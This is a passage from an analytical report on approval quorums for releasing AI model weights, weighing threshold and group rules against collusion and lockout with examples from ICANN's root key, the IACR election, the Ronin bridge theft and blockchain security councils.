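| One from each group | 0.29% | 1.2% | 0.30% | 6.2% |
| 5 of 9, with one from each | 0.003% | 0.98% | 0.35% | 6.2% |
| Two from each group | near 0 | 0.12% | 8.2% | 14% |
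| Any two groups, two members each | 0.016% | 3.2% | 0.23% | 0.65% |

If the keyholders are independent, a plain 5 of 9 protects better than "one from each" against both collusion and lockout. A conspirator has to win over five people instead of three, and no three absences can lock the company out. Adding floors to the 5-of-9 rule then brings almost no benefit and makes lockout more likely. The chance of capture stays at about 0.003 percent, while the chance of lockout rises from 0.09 to 0.35 percent.

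Floors help only when members of a group fail together. With blocs, they cut the 5-of-9 rule's chance of capture from 3.6 to 0.98 percent. But the same correlation means that any group with a floor can block access by accident. The chance of lockout rises from 0.86 to 6.2 percent, nearly all of it from cases in which the company has lost one entire group.

The company can improve on this a little by capping how many approvals from any one group count toward the five. With a cap of two, capture falls from 0.98 to 0.54 percent and lockout rises only from 6.2 to 6.4 percent.

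The "any two groups" rule handles both collusion and unavailability slightly worse than a plain 5 of 9 when keyholders are independent, and slightly better when they are not. It still works if one group is lost, but two captured groups are enough to open the weights.

The table treats the three groups as equally likely to yield, which understates the risk from staff. If the chief executive already controls all three employees and the other assumptions stay the same, the chance of capture is 100 percent under 3 of 9, 22 percent under 5 of 9 and 20 percent under "any two groups". Floors help most in this case, lowering the chance to 5.2 percent under either rule that requires one approval from each group and to 1.1 percent under two from each.

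### Where the ranking changes

With the other inputs unchanged, a "one from each" rule becomes harder to capture than a plain 5 of 9 once each group has about a 2.6 percent chance of acting as a bloc. A company that thinks its staff have a one-in-forty chance of following an improper order together is close to that threshold.

Which rule is more available depends on how long the company can wait. If each keyholder is independently unreachable 10 percent of the time, 5 of 9 is more available. Above about 23 or 24 percent, "one from each" is more available. In an emergency over a holiday weekend, when perhaps 40 percent of keyholders are unreachable, 5 of 9 would lock the company out 27 percent of the time and "one from each" 18 percent.

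Choosing between 5 of 9 with and without floors also requires a judgement about harm. The expected harm in a year is

A × H × P(capture) + L × K × P(lockout)

where A and L are the numbers of illegitimate and legitimate requests, and H and K are the harms from one capture and one lockout. With the inputs above, floors avert 2.6 percentage points of capture and add 5.4 points of lockout. They are worth having if A × H is at least about twice L × K. The next table gives this break-even ratio for other inputs.

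| Chance that a group yields as a bloc | Group loss 0.5% | Group loss 2% | Group loss 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 31 | 71 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.97 |

A ratio of 2 favours floors only if a capture is much more harmful than a lockout, because legitimate requests should be far more common than illegitimate ones. If the company expects 1,000 legitimate requests for each illegitimate one, a capture has to be 2,000 times as harmful as a lockout to justify floors. That seems plausible for exporting a plain copy of a dangerous model, but less so for a routine change to the serving software. The company could reasonably use floors for exports and a plain threshold for some other operations.

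Moving along a row of the table helps as much as moving down it. Reducing the chance of losing a group from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, for example by appointing deputies, cuts the break-even ratio by more than two-thirds without making the rule weaker against collusion.

### More people or more groups

Cryptocurrency owners face a similar choice, and Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, solve a simplified version of it. They write the threshold as a fraction, t = m/n, and assume that the owner can assemble enough signatures with probability 1 − at²/2 and an attacker with probability 1 − bt²/2, where b here measures how quickly a higher threshold stops the attacker. If both succeed, a coin toss decides who gets the money. The threshold with the smallest expected loss is

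t = √((b − a) / (ab))

With a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best threshold is 0.77, or about 7 of 9. Ray and Saraswathi also find that better security, such as a safe, calls for a higher threshold, even though it already makes theft less likely. In their model, better security makes each additional required signature a bigger obstacle to the thief, while the burden on the owner stays the same.

The formula does not apply directly to model weights. It assigns the same loss to a theft and a lockout, because either way the owner has lost the coins. But a company whose model has been stolen still has its own copy, and the harm falls largely on other people. The formula also treats the owner's and the attacker's chances as independent.

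Ray and Saraswathi assume that schemes with the same fraction are equivalent, while noting that in practice they may differ. The binomial formulas show that they differ a great deal:

| Rule | Capture, independent | Lockout, independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.009% | 1.6% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.0001% | 0.83% |

Adding people and raising the threshold in proportion reduces both risks, provided the new people are independent. Adding people without raising the threshold makes theft easier. If a thief has a 5 percent chance of breaking into each keyholder's device, the chance of obtaining at least three shares is 0.12 percent with five keyholders, 0.84 percent with nine and 3.6 percent with 15. With 15 keyholders, raising the threshold from three to five lowers the chance to 0.06 percent.

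That calculation assumes that an attacker must compromise each device separately. If the company issues the same phone to all its staff, one flaw may expose every staff share at once, even if every employee is honest. The groups that matter for theft are people with the same equipment and administrators, and these may not match the groups that matter for pressure from a superior.

Adding members also stops reducing the risk of capture once members mostly yield as blocs. However many people the company adds to the same three equal groups, a simple majority rule has at least a 2.8 percent chance of capture, because that is the chance that two or more groups yield.

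Adding groups helps. Suppose the company could find five groups of three that fail separately, and required two members from each of any three groups. Under the same assumptions, the chance of capture would be 1.0 percent, about the same as for 5 of 9 with floors, but the chance of lockout would be 0.10 percent instead of 6.2 percent. Such groups are hard to find, because staff in different departments still answer to the same chief executive.

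### Shares that every quorum needs

Some rules give one person a share that every quorum needs. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* calls this a crucial share and points out that it brings back the risk secret sharing was meant to remove, since its holder can lose it or refuse to help.

If each keyholder is unreachable 10 percent of the time, a rule with one crucial share locks the company out at least 10 percent of the time, however many other people could approve. One of the paper's examples is a vault that opens only with the codes of both the owner and the head of security, plus two more from managers and shift leaders. At that rate, it would be impossible to open about 19 percent of the time.

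The paper's remedy is a crucial compartment, a group that must take part but has its own internal threshold. If any one of three directors can act for the group and their absences are independent, the group's absence locks the company out only 0.1 percent of the time. A group floor works the same way, so the company has to add the chance that the whole group is unavailable to its lockout risk.

A redundant share is a copy of somebody else's, and the two count only once. In the vault example, all three shift leaders hold copies of one share, so two of them cannot supply both of the remaining codes. A company could also give copies of one share to people it expects to act as one, such as a chief executive and a personal assistant. Either could then stand in for the other, but together they would count as only one approval.

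In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues use robustness to measure how much loss a structure can survive. Robustness is the smallest number of absences that makes the secret impossible to rebuild, which is the size of the smallest blocking set. If every minimal qualified set has k of the n members, robustness is at most n − k + 1. A 5-of-9 rule reaches this limit, with a robustness of 9 − 5 + 1 = 5. For "one from each group", the limit is 9 − 3 + 1 = 7, but robustness is only 3.

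Robustness measures the worst case. "One from each" and 7 of 9 both have a robustness of 3, but three absences block the first rule only if they remove one of the three groups entirely, while any of the 84 possible trios blocks the second. Independent absences therefore lock the company out 0.30 percent of the time under "one from each" and 5.3 percent under 7 of 9. Robustness is more useful for assessing sabotage, because a saboteur would pick the three people who matter, while the lockout probability is more useful for assessing accidents.

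### The price of a quorum

The probabilities so far describe how people respond to a request, not what it would take to change their minds. A conspirator with money would look for the qualified set that is cheapest to bribe. For illustration, suppose bribing an employee costs $1 million, an outsider $2 million and a director $5 million.

| Rule | Cheapest capture | Cheapest capture if the staff already obey | Cheapest sabotage |
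|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 9 | $3m | $0 | $14m |
| Any 5 of 9 | $7m | $4m | $7m |
| Any 7 of 9 | $14m | $11m | $3m |
| One from each group | $8m | $7m | $3m |
| 5 of 9, with one from each | $10m | $7m | $3m |
| Two from each group | $16m | $14m | $2m |
| Any two groups, two members each | $6m | $4m | $6m |

A floor raises the cost of capturing a quorum only when it requires someone expensive. At these prices, "one from each" costs more to capture than 5 of 9 because it requires a director. If everyone cost the same, "one from each" would cost less, since it needs only three people. The last column gives the cost of the cheapest blocking set, using the same figures. In practice, people would probably charge less to refuse than to approve, because refusing a legitimate request looks like caution.

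None of these sums would deter a state, or anyone who expected to make billions from the model. The risk of exposure may matter more than the money. Suppose an employee would report a conspirator's approach with probability 10 percent, and a director or outsider with probability 30 percent. If three employees are enough, and everyone who doesn't report the approach agrees to help, the conspirator goes unreported with probability 0.9³, or 73 percent. Under "one from each", the figure is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 44 percent. Under 5 of 9, it is 0.9³ × 0.7², or 36 percent, because the conspirator has to approach five people.

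Requiring more approvals therefore protects the weights even when each person is fairly easy to corrupt, but only if keyholders can report to someone outside the conspiracy. For example, an employee who can complain only to the chief executive does not protect the weights from the chief executive.

### Making colluders traceable

Copying a share leaves no trace, so its holder may be able to sell it with little risk. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine a buyer who advertises online for shares of a secret, pays well for them and promises the sellers immunity. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, describe the same weakness in threshold decryption, where a quorum can make "a risk-free profit" by selling a decryption key that reveals nothing about who sold it.

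Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing to identify such sellers. In their model, some keyholders build their shares into a reconstruction box, a program that outputs the secret once a buyer adds enough other shares. An investigator who obtains the box feeds it test inputs and works out from its outputs whose shares it contains.

Tracing works only on coalitions too small to open the secret themselves. As *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) explains, a larger coalition can rebuild the secret and sell the secret itself, which leaves nothing to trace. For model weights, tracing could therefore deter one director from selling a share, but it would not identify a full quorum that had sold the key.

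Group rules complicate this because the size of a coalition no longer determines whether it can open the secret. Under "one from each", three directors and three employees cannot open the weights, but they could still sell a box that needs only one outsider's share. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, found that earlier definitions become meaningless when extended to such rules in the natural way. They also found it easy to build boxes that defeated all the earlier schemes, which would include those that Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024) proposed in *Traceable Secret Sharing*. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* presents new constructions that cover group rules, and Farràs and Guiot (2025) present another in *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures*.

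This work so far consists of definitions and proofs. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) also proves an impossibility result for boxes that can remember earlier queries. The simplest way to build a group floor is to give all three directors the same number. A company would also have to stop doing that, because the directors' copies are indistinguishable.

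### Making collusion unprofitable

Another line of research tries to give members of a colluding quorum a reason to inform on each other. In *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag (2019) have each keyholder pay a deposit into an escrow, such as an automatic contract on a blockchain. Anybody who proves that a quorum has colluded receives a reward, and the escrow destroys everybody else's deposit. If the deposits and reward are the right size, each conspirator does better by informing than by staying loyal, and people who expect this should not conspire in the first place.

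The distinction between participants and the entities they belong to also applies to groups. Different participants may belong to the same entity and so share one set of interests. A person who controls three shares will never inform on themselves.

The scheme punishes innocent keyholders as well, because proof that somebody rebuilt the key does not show who did it. Gong and colleagues put numbers on the simplest version, in which the first person to prove knowledge of the secret gets a reward and everyone else pays a penalty. It deters collusion if

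½ × (penalty + fee − reward) > V

where V is the most the secret could be worth to a colluder and the fee is what each keyholder earns for taking part. The penalty must therefore be roughly twice the value of the secret. A director might accept that for a modest cryptocurrency wallet, but nobody could put down a deposit of twice the value of a frontier model.

The condition also assumes that every quorum contains at least two people who care only about money. If four of the five members in a 5-of-9 quorum are malicious, the mechanism stops working and can penalise the four keyholders who took no part.

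Gong and colleagues propose trackable access structures, in which knowing a few confessed colluders is enough to identify the rest, to avoid punishing the innocent. Under a 2-trackable rule, any two people belong to at most one minimal qualified set. "One from each group" is not 2-trackable because a director and an employee who confess could have worked with any of the three outsiders.

A company could make that rule trackable by keeping only nine of its 27 minimal sets. It would number the members of each group from 1 to 3 and accept a trio only if its numbers add up to a multiple of 3. Director 1 and employee 2 could then get approval only with outsider 3. With independent keyholders, the chance of lockout rises only from 0.30 to 0.32 percent, because other trios are usually available, and the chance of capture falls from 0.29 to 0.11 percent. With blocs, the chance of capture falls only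 from 1.2 to 1.1 percent.

The benefit for deterrence is smaller than it looks. For quorums of three, Gong and colleagues' mechanism for 2-trackable rules protects innocent people even if two keyholders are malicious, but it deters collusion only if none of them are. One keyholder with a political motive would be enough to undermine the deterrence. Keyholders would also find the rule hard to remember.

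Anyone running one of these schemes also needs evidence of collusion. Signing each share, so that a signed share in the wrong hands proves misconduct, does not work. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) explains that colluders can strip off the signatures, or use multi-party computation to get the secret without showing each other their shares.

In their alternative, rebuilding the secret takes a huge number of hash calculations. One machine can do these quickly, but machines that distrust each other cannot do them jointly at any useful speed. At least one colluder therefore has to do the calculations alone, and that person ends up with a proof that can convince an outside judge. Honest keyholders are safe even if the dealer and all the others try to frame them.

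The protection disappears if one party controls a full quorum. In a notice, IACR (2025), the cryptographers' association, describes the guarantee as holding as long as there is no large coalition of mutually trusting parties. That guarantee is poorly suited to the threat from a chief executive. If five subordinates hand over their shares, the chief executive can rebuild the key alone and also holds the proof.

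These schemes also treat any early reconstruction as misconduct, but a company sometimes rebuilds its key legitimately. Threshold decryption would make the evidence clearer because no honest procedure ever rebuilds the long-term key, so anybody who can prove knowledge of it has shown that a quorum misbehaved. However, colluders who used threshold decryption to unlock one file would not produce that evidence.

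Conspirators can also punish informers. In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study colluders who set up their own contract, which destroys everyone's deposits if anybody informs. They prove that no reward scheme is safe against every such contract, even if informers are anonymous and their proof identifies every colluder, because large enough deposits always make silence the better choice.

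A well-designed scheme can still force conspirators to deposit more money than the honest system requires. In a quorum of t members, for each extra dollar the company requires from a keyholder, the colluders need about t − 1 extra dollars each to enforce silence. In an example from Kelkar and colleagues with 1,000 participants, an extra $1,000 each protects against retaliation deposits of up to roughly $1 million, but in a quorum of five it protects against only $4,000. Their method suits large networks of strangers, and a company with nine keyholders would gain little from it.

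A chief executive doesn't need a contract to punish informers among the staff, because the threat of dismissal deters them at no cost. That threat doesn't work on an outsider whom the company cannot dismiss, and an outsider who reports being asked to collude needs neither a deposit nor a cryptographic proof to start an investigation.

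## What quorums already in use have shown

AI companies publish almost nothing about how their approval rules have worked. The closest evidence comes from groups that share control of other things, such as the internet's root key, a professional society's ballots and the money on a cryptocurrency bridge. The society lost its ballots because too few keyholders could still approve opening them, and the bridge lost its money because an attacker gained control of enough keys to approve withdrawals.

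### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names, such as website names, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since July 2010 its top level, the root zone, has carried digital signatures so that computers can detect forged entries. Those signatures all depend on one private key, the root key-signing key. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps this key at two American sites through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). It is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key without revealing it.

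| Group | Who they are | What they hold | How many must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto Officers | Seven outside volunteers at each site | Keys to deposit boxes containing the modules' credentials | Three, for any use of the root key |
| Recovery Key Share Holders | Seven other outside volunteers | Shares of the key that encrypts the backups | Five, to restore a backup when no working module is left |
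| Staff | ICANN and PTI employees in separate roles | The buildings, safes, modules and encrypted backups | Several, at every ceremony |

ICANN, which manages the root zone under the name IANA, sets both thresholds in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The policy requires the officers to come from "organizationally separate parties" with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The officers therefore cannot work for the operators or all share another employer. A company choosing outsiders to guard model weights could copy both conditions.

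The officers' threshold favours availability, while the recovery threshold favours secrecy. Five officers at a site would have to be absent to stop a ceremony, but three missing share holders can stop a recovery. A lower threshold suits the officers because three corrupt officers would still need ICANN's staff and building. A higher one suits the share holders because they keep their shares all year in places ICANN does not control, though five corrupt share holders would still need an encrypted backup from ICANN's safe. Each share holder must prove once a year that they still have their share, and the policy provides for recovery once two shares are lost, which leaves only the five needed.

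ICANN also divides the staff's work. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) lists separate roles for a ceremony administrator, a safe security controller, a system administrator and an internal witness. According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, the ceremony is designed to keep the chance that conspirators could compromise the key below one in a million, assuming that 5 percent of participants are dishonest.

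A rough calculation shows what that target assumes. If each of seven officers is dishonest with probability 5 percent, independently of the rest, at least three are dishonest 0.38 percent of the time. Officers alone therefore fall far short of one in a million. If the conspirators also need three particular employees, each dishonest with the same probability, the chance falls to

0.0038 × 0.05³ ≈ 1 in 2 million,

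which meets the target. But those three employees work for the same organisation. If there were a 10 percent chance that they would follow an improper order together, the overall chance would rise to about 1 in 2,700. The target depends on treating colleagues as strangers, which is the mistake that group rules are supposed to correct. The current policy contains no such figure.

The outsiders were also meant to improve confidence in the new system, a purpose that has little to do with collusion. Lamb (2010), in *A provisional approach to DNSSEC Root Key Management*, gave this as ICANN's goal and proposed the 14 officers and seven share holders that make up the pool today. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* describes the officers as witnesses who report to the wider internet community that ICANN ran the ceremony properly.

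### What the root key's staff can do without the outsiders

The officers are better able to witness misuse than to prevent it. Each brings a physical key to a deposit box at the site, not a share of the root key, and the credential inside the box never leaves the building. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy prints. The PIN therefore protects nothing, and only metal boxes separate the staff from the credentials.

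IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) gives ICANN's staff instructions for opening the officers' locked boxes. If the officers cannot attend and the existing signatures will expire before a new date is possible, the staff drill the boxes, film the event and sign statements about it. If time allows, they ask the officers to send in their keys instead. If neither site is accessible, the staff create a temporary root key in another module and publish it. They also make a new key if the last working module fails and the recovery share holders are unavailable.

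So the outsiders cannot veto the use of the root key. If they are absent, the staff have to drill open the boxes on camera, and anyone who did this without a good reason would have to explain it. This makes secret misuse difficult, which matches the policy's statement that undetected theft or unauthorised use is "completely unacceptable". It would do much less to stop an organisation whose leaders were willing to misuse the key openly.

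ICANN has had to use some of this flexibility. In February 2020 a safe at the California site would not open shortly before a ceremony, which took place four days late. The delay was harmless because ICANN works well ahead. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), ICANN signed the material for the quarter starting in April at the ceremony of 11 February 2026, and had reserved the next day in case of trouble.

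On 7 April 2020, during the pandemic, ICANN added a procedure for long absences of staff or officers, under which it signs further ahead than usual and stores the extra signatures. At a ceremony later that month, staff used deposit-box keys that officers had mailed in, while the officers watched over the internet. ICANN signed enough material for three quarters in one session. The rule still counted three officers, but for that session staff controlled the building and had the keys, so the officers could refuse permission but could not physically stop staff from opening the boxes.

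Changing the key is slow. ICANN planned to replace it every three years, but the pandemic and a change of modules delayed the replacement that was to follow the one in 2018. The new key first appeared in the root zone in January 2025 and is due to take over the signing on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Among resolvers (the servers that look up names) that report their status, more than 95 percent already recognise the new key.

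No misuse of the root key has come to light in 16 years, but this is limited evidence that the quorum prevents misuse, because a thief would find the key hard to turn into money. The thief would have to send forged records to other people's computers, where somebody might notice them. There is better evidence that a quorum can meet reliably. Volunteers from different organisations have kept a strict routine going through a jammed safe and a pandemic, helped by a fixed calendar, 30 days' notice and a script. Requests to open model weights will rarely be as predictable.

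### The cryptographers' lost election

In late 2025 IACR, the cryptographers' association, held an online vote for three directors and four officers. It used Helios, a system that keeps ballots encrypted until trustees decrypt the result together. The trustees were the three members of the IACR election committee, and all three had to take part. The association said it required this so that no two trustees could fix the result or read individual votes, as quoted in Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*.

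After voting closed, Yung could not find his private key. Nobody could decrypt the result without it, and the association had no other copy. On 21 November it announced that the election was void and began a new one. It was to run until 20 December with the same electoral roll, NDTV reports. According to heise online's *WTF*, decrypting future results would require only two of the three keys, and trustees would have to follow a set procedure for handling them. Yung resigned as a trustee.

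This lockout happened without bad faith or a break in the encryption, even though the people involved knew more about keys than almost any company's directors would. Ben Adida, the engineer behind Helios, told *The New York Times* that managing secret keys is the hardest part of such a system "even among the world's best cryptographers", according to a passage a reader quotes under Schneier's post. He also said that errors had been rare in the association's elections, so one lost key does not show how often trustees lose keys.

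A group rule can easily reproduce the association's 3-of-3 rule. This happens if a company requires approval from a director, an employee and an outsider, but appoints only one person to each group. Requiring a minimum number of approvals from each group is safe only when each group has more members than that minimum.

The new rule lets two trustees do together what the association had said no two should be able to do, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Readers of Schneier's post noticed this at once, and one, Clive Robinson, proposed requiring three of five trustees instead. Two trustees would again be too few to collude successfully, and the association could lose two keys without losing an election. The three rules compare as follows, using the earlier guesses of 5 percent for dishonesty and 10 percent for absence.

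| Rule | Capture | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 (before) | 0.01% | 27% |
| 2 of 3 (after) | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 (Robinson's proposal) | 0.12% | 0.86% |

A three-of-five quorum tolerates one more lost key than two of three and requires one more trustee to collude. It needs two more trustees, who should be easy to find in an association with thousands of members. The association may have chosen two of three as a quick repair that fitted its existing committee, which is defensible for a society's election, but a company should not copy it.

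The trustees were also less separate than the association implied when it called them "independent" in its statement. The minutes of an October 2025 IACR board meeting list all three as board members, two of them elected directors and one appointed. Yung's replacement was Michel Abdalla, the association's president, whose own post was one of the seven up for election. There is no sign that any of them would have misused a key. But the association chose a rule that guards against collusion and then drew everyone from one small board, so it accepted the rule's full risk to availability and got rather less protection than three unconnected trustees would have given.

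The same minutes record directors voting by proxy for absent colleagues. This is ordinary practice on boards, and directors who become keyholders may expect to do the same. A quorum on model weights would have to forbid it, because a proxy lets one person supply two approvals.

### The theft from the Ronin bridge

Ronin is a blockchain, a shared public ledger, built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. Players moved money onto it through a bridge, which held their deposits on the larger Ethereum blockchain and paid them out on request. Nine validators (computers that check transactions) oversaw the bridge, and a withdrawal needed signatures from at least five of them. Nominally, this was the 5-of-9 threshold that did well in the earlier calculations as long as the keyholders were independent.

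Sky Mavis, the company that makes the game Axie Infinity, ran four of the nine validators on the game's Ronin network, so anyone who broke into the company needed only one more signature to approve a transaction. Another validator belonged to the Axie DAO, the game's community organisation. In November 2021, when heavy traffic was overloading the network, the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody withdrew the permission.

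On 23 March 2022, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used the company's four keys and the old permission to produce five valid signatures. In two transactions they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, worth roughly $600 million in total. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user complained that they could not withdraw money. US authorities attributed it to North Korean state hackers.

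The attackers got the same result as if five keyholders had agreed to an illegitimate request, without persuading or bribing any of them. They had to defeat only one organisation's security, so the chance of capture was roughly the chance that a skilled state attacker could get into one games company.

Capping each organisation at two of the five required signatures would have made the theft much harder. Sky Mavis's four signatures would have counted as two, so even with the DAO's signature the attackers would have had only three, and they would have needed to break into two more organisations. A cap based on a list of keyholders' names would still have treated the DAO's validator as independent, which it was in law but not in practice. The same problem would arise with model weights if the company's IT department could reset a director's security device, or if an outside keyholder's assistant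 signed routine approvals. Checking that keyholders are independent therefore means finding out who else can produce each one's approval.

After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the number of validators needed to approve a withdrawal from five of nine to eight. The company held four of the nine, so it could then have blocked every withdrawal alone, but the change was an emergency measure while new validators joined.

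In August 2024 the bridge failed again. An upgrade approved through Ronin's own process left out a step that set the validators' total voting weight. The software calculated the number of signatures needed as a share of that total, got zero, and began to accept withdrawals that no validator had signed. The people who took about $12 million from the bridge later returned it. Honest validators and secure keys would not have prevented this. Earlier sections described how an administrator who can change the software could bypass the quorum on purpose, and Ronin's upgrade shows that approvers can also do so by accident.

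### Councils that can rewrite a blockchain

The closest public parallels to a composition rule are the security councils of Ethereum's "layer 2" networks. These networks handle transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, while a contract on Ethereum holds their users' deposits. Someone must be able to fix flaws in that contract, but anyone who can do so can also empty it. A security council is a group of named people and organisations who hold that power jointly.

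L2BEAT, an independent organisation that rates the networks, sets conditions that a council must meet before a network can earn a middle rating called Stage 1. The council needs at least eight members, a threshold of at least 75 percent, and enough members from outside the team that runs the network to block a decision. The last condition ensures that every quorum includes at least one outsider, although no software counts the outsiders' signatures. In a council of eight that needs six approvals, for example, three outsiders are enough because the five insiders are one short of a quorum.

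An AI company could ensure in the same way that every approval includes an outsider, by giving insiders fewer seats than an ordinary threshold requires. This needs no special cryptography, and a director can check it by counting seats. But the guarantee lasts only as long as the seats stay filled as planned. If one of the three outsiders takes a job at the company, six insiders can act alone, and the software will still accept their approvals.

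The constitution of Arbitrum, one of the largest of these networks, gave the council 12 members, required nine of them for emergency action and allowed no more than three from the same organisation or group of related organisations. The stated purpose of the cap was to keep any one organisation from controlling or even vetoing a decision. Three seats are too few to do either, because blocking emergency action takes four members, and any nine members must come from at least three organisations.

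However, the cap covers only employers, and keyholders face other pressures too. Holders of Arbitrum's own currency elect the whole council, half of it every six months, with votes in proportion to their holdings. Judged by who appoints and removes them, all 12 members belong to one group. A company that applied the Arbitrum rule to its weights could end up with nine people from nine employers who all owed their seats to the chief executive.

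ZKsync, another of these networks, went further in the system it adopted in 2024. An emergency upgrade needed approval from nine of the 12 members of a security council, five of the eight members of a separate body, the Guardians, and the foundation that supports the network. Under this nested quorum, with a floor in each of three groups, no single body could push through an upgrade. The foundation could block one by itself, however, because it was a single-member group, which Anchorage Digital's documentation showed to be a veto. Even if the foundation always answered, either the council or the Guardians would fall short of a quorum about 3 percent of the time if each member were independently out of reach 10 percent of the time.

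ZKsync reduced that risk by setting a much lower threshold for a less dangerous act. Three council members could freeze the network for 12 hours, which gave everyone else time to gather without giving the three any power over users' money. A company could similarly let a few keyholders suspend the release of keys while still requiring a full quorum to open the weights.

In April 2025 an attacker took over a single administrator account that controlled coins left over from a ZKsync giveaway, and used it to create about $5 million worth of ZKsync's currency. The council's upgrade rule did not cover the contracts involved, just as a quorum on a key does not protect a researcher's forgotten copy of the weights.

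Councils also leave better records than a company would, because they act on public blockchains, where anyone can look up which upgrades a council carried out and when. But the ledger shows when a change took effect, not when members first learned of the problem, so a council that took two days to collect its ninth signature can appear to have acted within seconds.

### How far the cases carry over to model weights

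Most of these organisations could repair the damage. ICANN can replace the root key, though a planned change takes well over a year. The cryptographers repeated their election within a month, and Sky Mavis arranged to reimburse Ronin's users. A company whose weights have been copied cannot repair the damage in these ways, because it cannot recall the thief's copy.

ICANN can let its staff drill open the safe deposit boxes in an emergency because misuse of the root key leaves traces and the key can be replaced. If a company let its staff force their way to an unencrypted copy of its weights, filming the break-in would document the loss but not limit it. Forced access to weights is therefore acceptable only if the retrieved copy still works only on approved machines.

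Lockout would also do less harm to the company than it did to the association. When the association lost its key, it lost the only record of the vote. If the company can't assemble a quorum for an export, its live model keeps running and its customers are still served. The company would come close to the association's position only if it were locked out of a cold backup and had also lost the live copies. The election is therefore a strong argument against requiring everyone's approval, but a weak one for accepting two approvals out of three on something as dangerous as an export.

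Attackers will also try harder to get model weights. A state's hackers attacked the bridge for its money, and they would probably go after a leading model too, as would the company's own leaders. Few people have had a reason to attack ICANN's system, so its record does not show how well its rule would hold up against them. The councils' record does not show this either, because a council member who approved a theft would do so in public, under a known name.

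Ronin's validators were servers that signed automatically, without anybody reading the request. They were more like the key service that releases keys to approved software than like nine people considering an export, so the lesson about shared control applies first to that service. Human keyholders can ask questions, and nine people who know each other will notice a request that is out of character. They can also talk privately, which makes it easier to plan a theft together.

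Ronin's loss went unnoticed for six days even though every transaction was on a public ledger. Copying weights from a server leaves no entry on any ledger outside the company, and the original stays in place.

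## Emergencies, lost shares and changes to the rule

A company can sensibly let a few keyholders stop access to model weights while requiring a full quorum to open them, because a mistaken freeze delays work but a mistaken export is permanent. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, points out that parties have to coordinate first when none of them can bring about a halt alone. They may not have time to do so in an emergency.

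### Stopping with fewer people

A freeze can cover new approvals or the live service. Freezing new approvals blocks exports, backups and configuration changes without customers noticing. Stopping the live service is harder, because the key service keeps releasing keys to software the quorum has already approved. The key service would have to stop renewing the servers' authorisations, after which each enclave wipes its key. With hourly renewals, the model would go offline within an hour.

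Suppose an improper export request arrives on a Friday evening and each of the nine keyholders has an even chance of seeing the alert within an hour. If any one of them can freeze new approvals, the chance that somebody can act within that hour is 1 − 0.5⁹, or 99.8 percent. If a freeze takes two people from the same group, the chance is 87.5 percent. But a one-person freeze is easy to abuse. If each keyholder has a 5 percent chance of freezing approvals for a bad reason in a given year, the chance of a bad freeze that year is 37 percent when one person can act alone and 2.2 percent when two people from one group must agree.

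A rule can provide both speed and restraint by letting a few people freeze access briefly and requiring more people for a longer freeze. ZKsync's *Schedule 3* lets three of the eight council members order a 12-hour freeze and six order a seven-day freeze. After both freezes, nobody can order another until an emergency upgrade passes, which requires approval from six council members, five Guardians and three signers from the foundation. Lido, a service that pools people's ether and stakes it on Ethereum, lets any single member of one committee halt new deposits so that one honest member can stop a colluding majority.

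A group could abuse the freeze by using it as leverage. Staff could freeze the weights during a pay dispute, or directors could do it to force out a chief executive. In a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, each side could freeze access and offer to restore it in return for concessions. A keyholder acting in bad faith will cite the same security reasons as an honest one.

A group whose approval is required can already block access to the weights by refusing to approve, so being able to freeze new approvals adds little to its bargaining power. Being able to freeze the live service adds much more, because the company loses revenue every hour the service is down. A company could therefore let any one group freeze new approvals but require two groups to agree before stopping the service.

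Lido's *CircuitBreaker* shows how to further limit the power to pause a system. A committee can pause a given part of the system once, for a period it doesn't choose, and needs a vote of Lido's governing community before it can pause that part again. The committee cannot lift the pause or move money. Lido set the initial pause at 21 days to allow about ten days for two votes, a four-day waiting period and a week for investigation. An AI company could set the length of its own freeze in the same way, based on how long it takes to convene the board and the outsiders.

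Optimism, another of Ethereum's layer 2 networks, makes repeated vetoes harder. According to Optimism's *Safer Safes*, one owner of a shared wallet can cancel a scheduled transaction, but cancelling the next takes two owners, and so on up to the number who could block it anyway by refusing to sign. This stops a lone objector from blocking every transaction. But the requirement returns to one as soon as a transaction goes through, so one owner could still cancel every second request.

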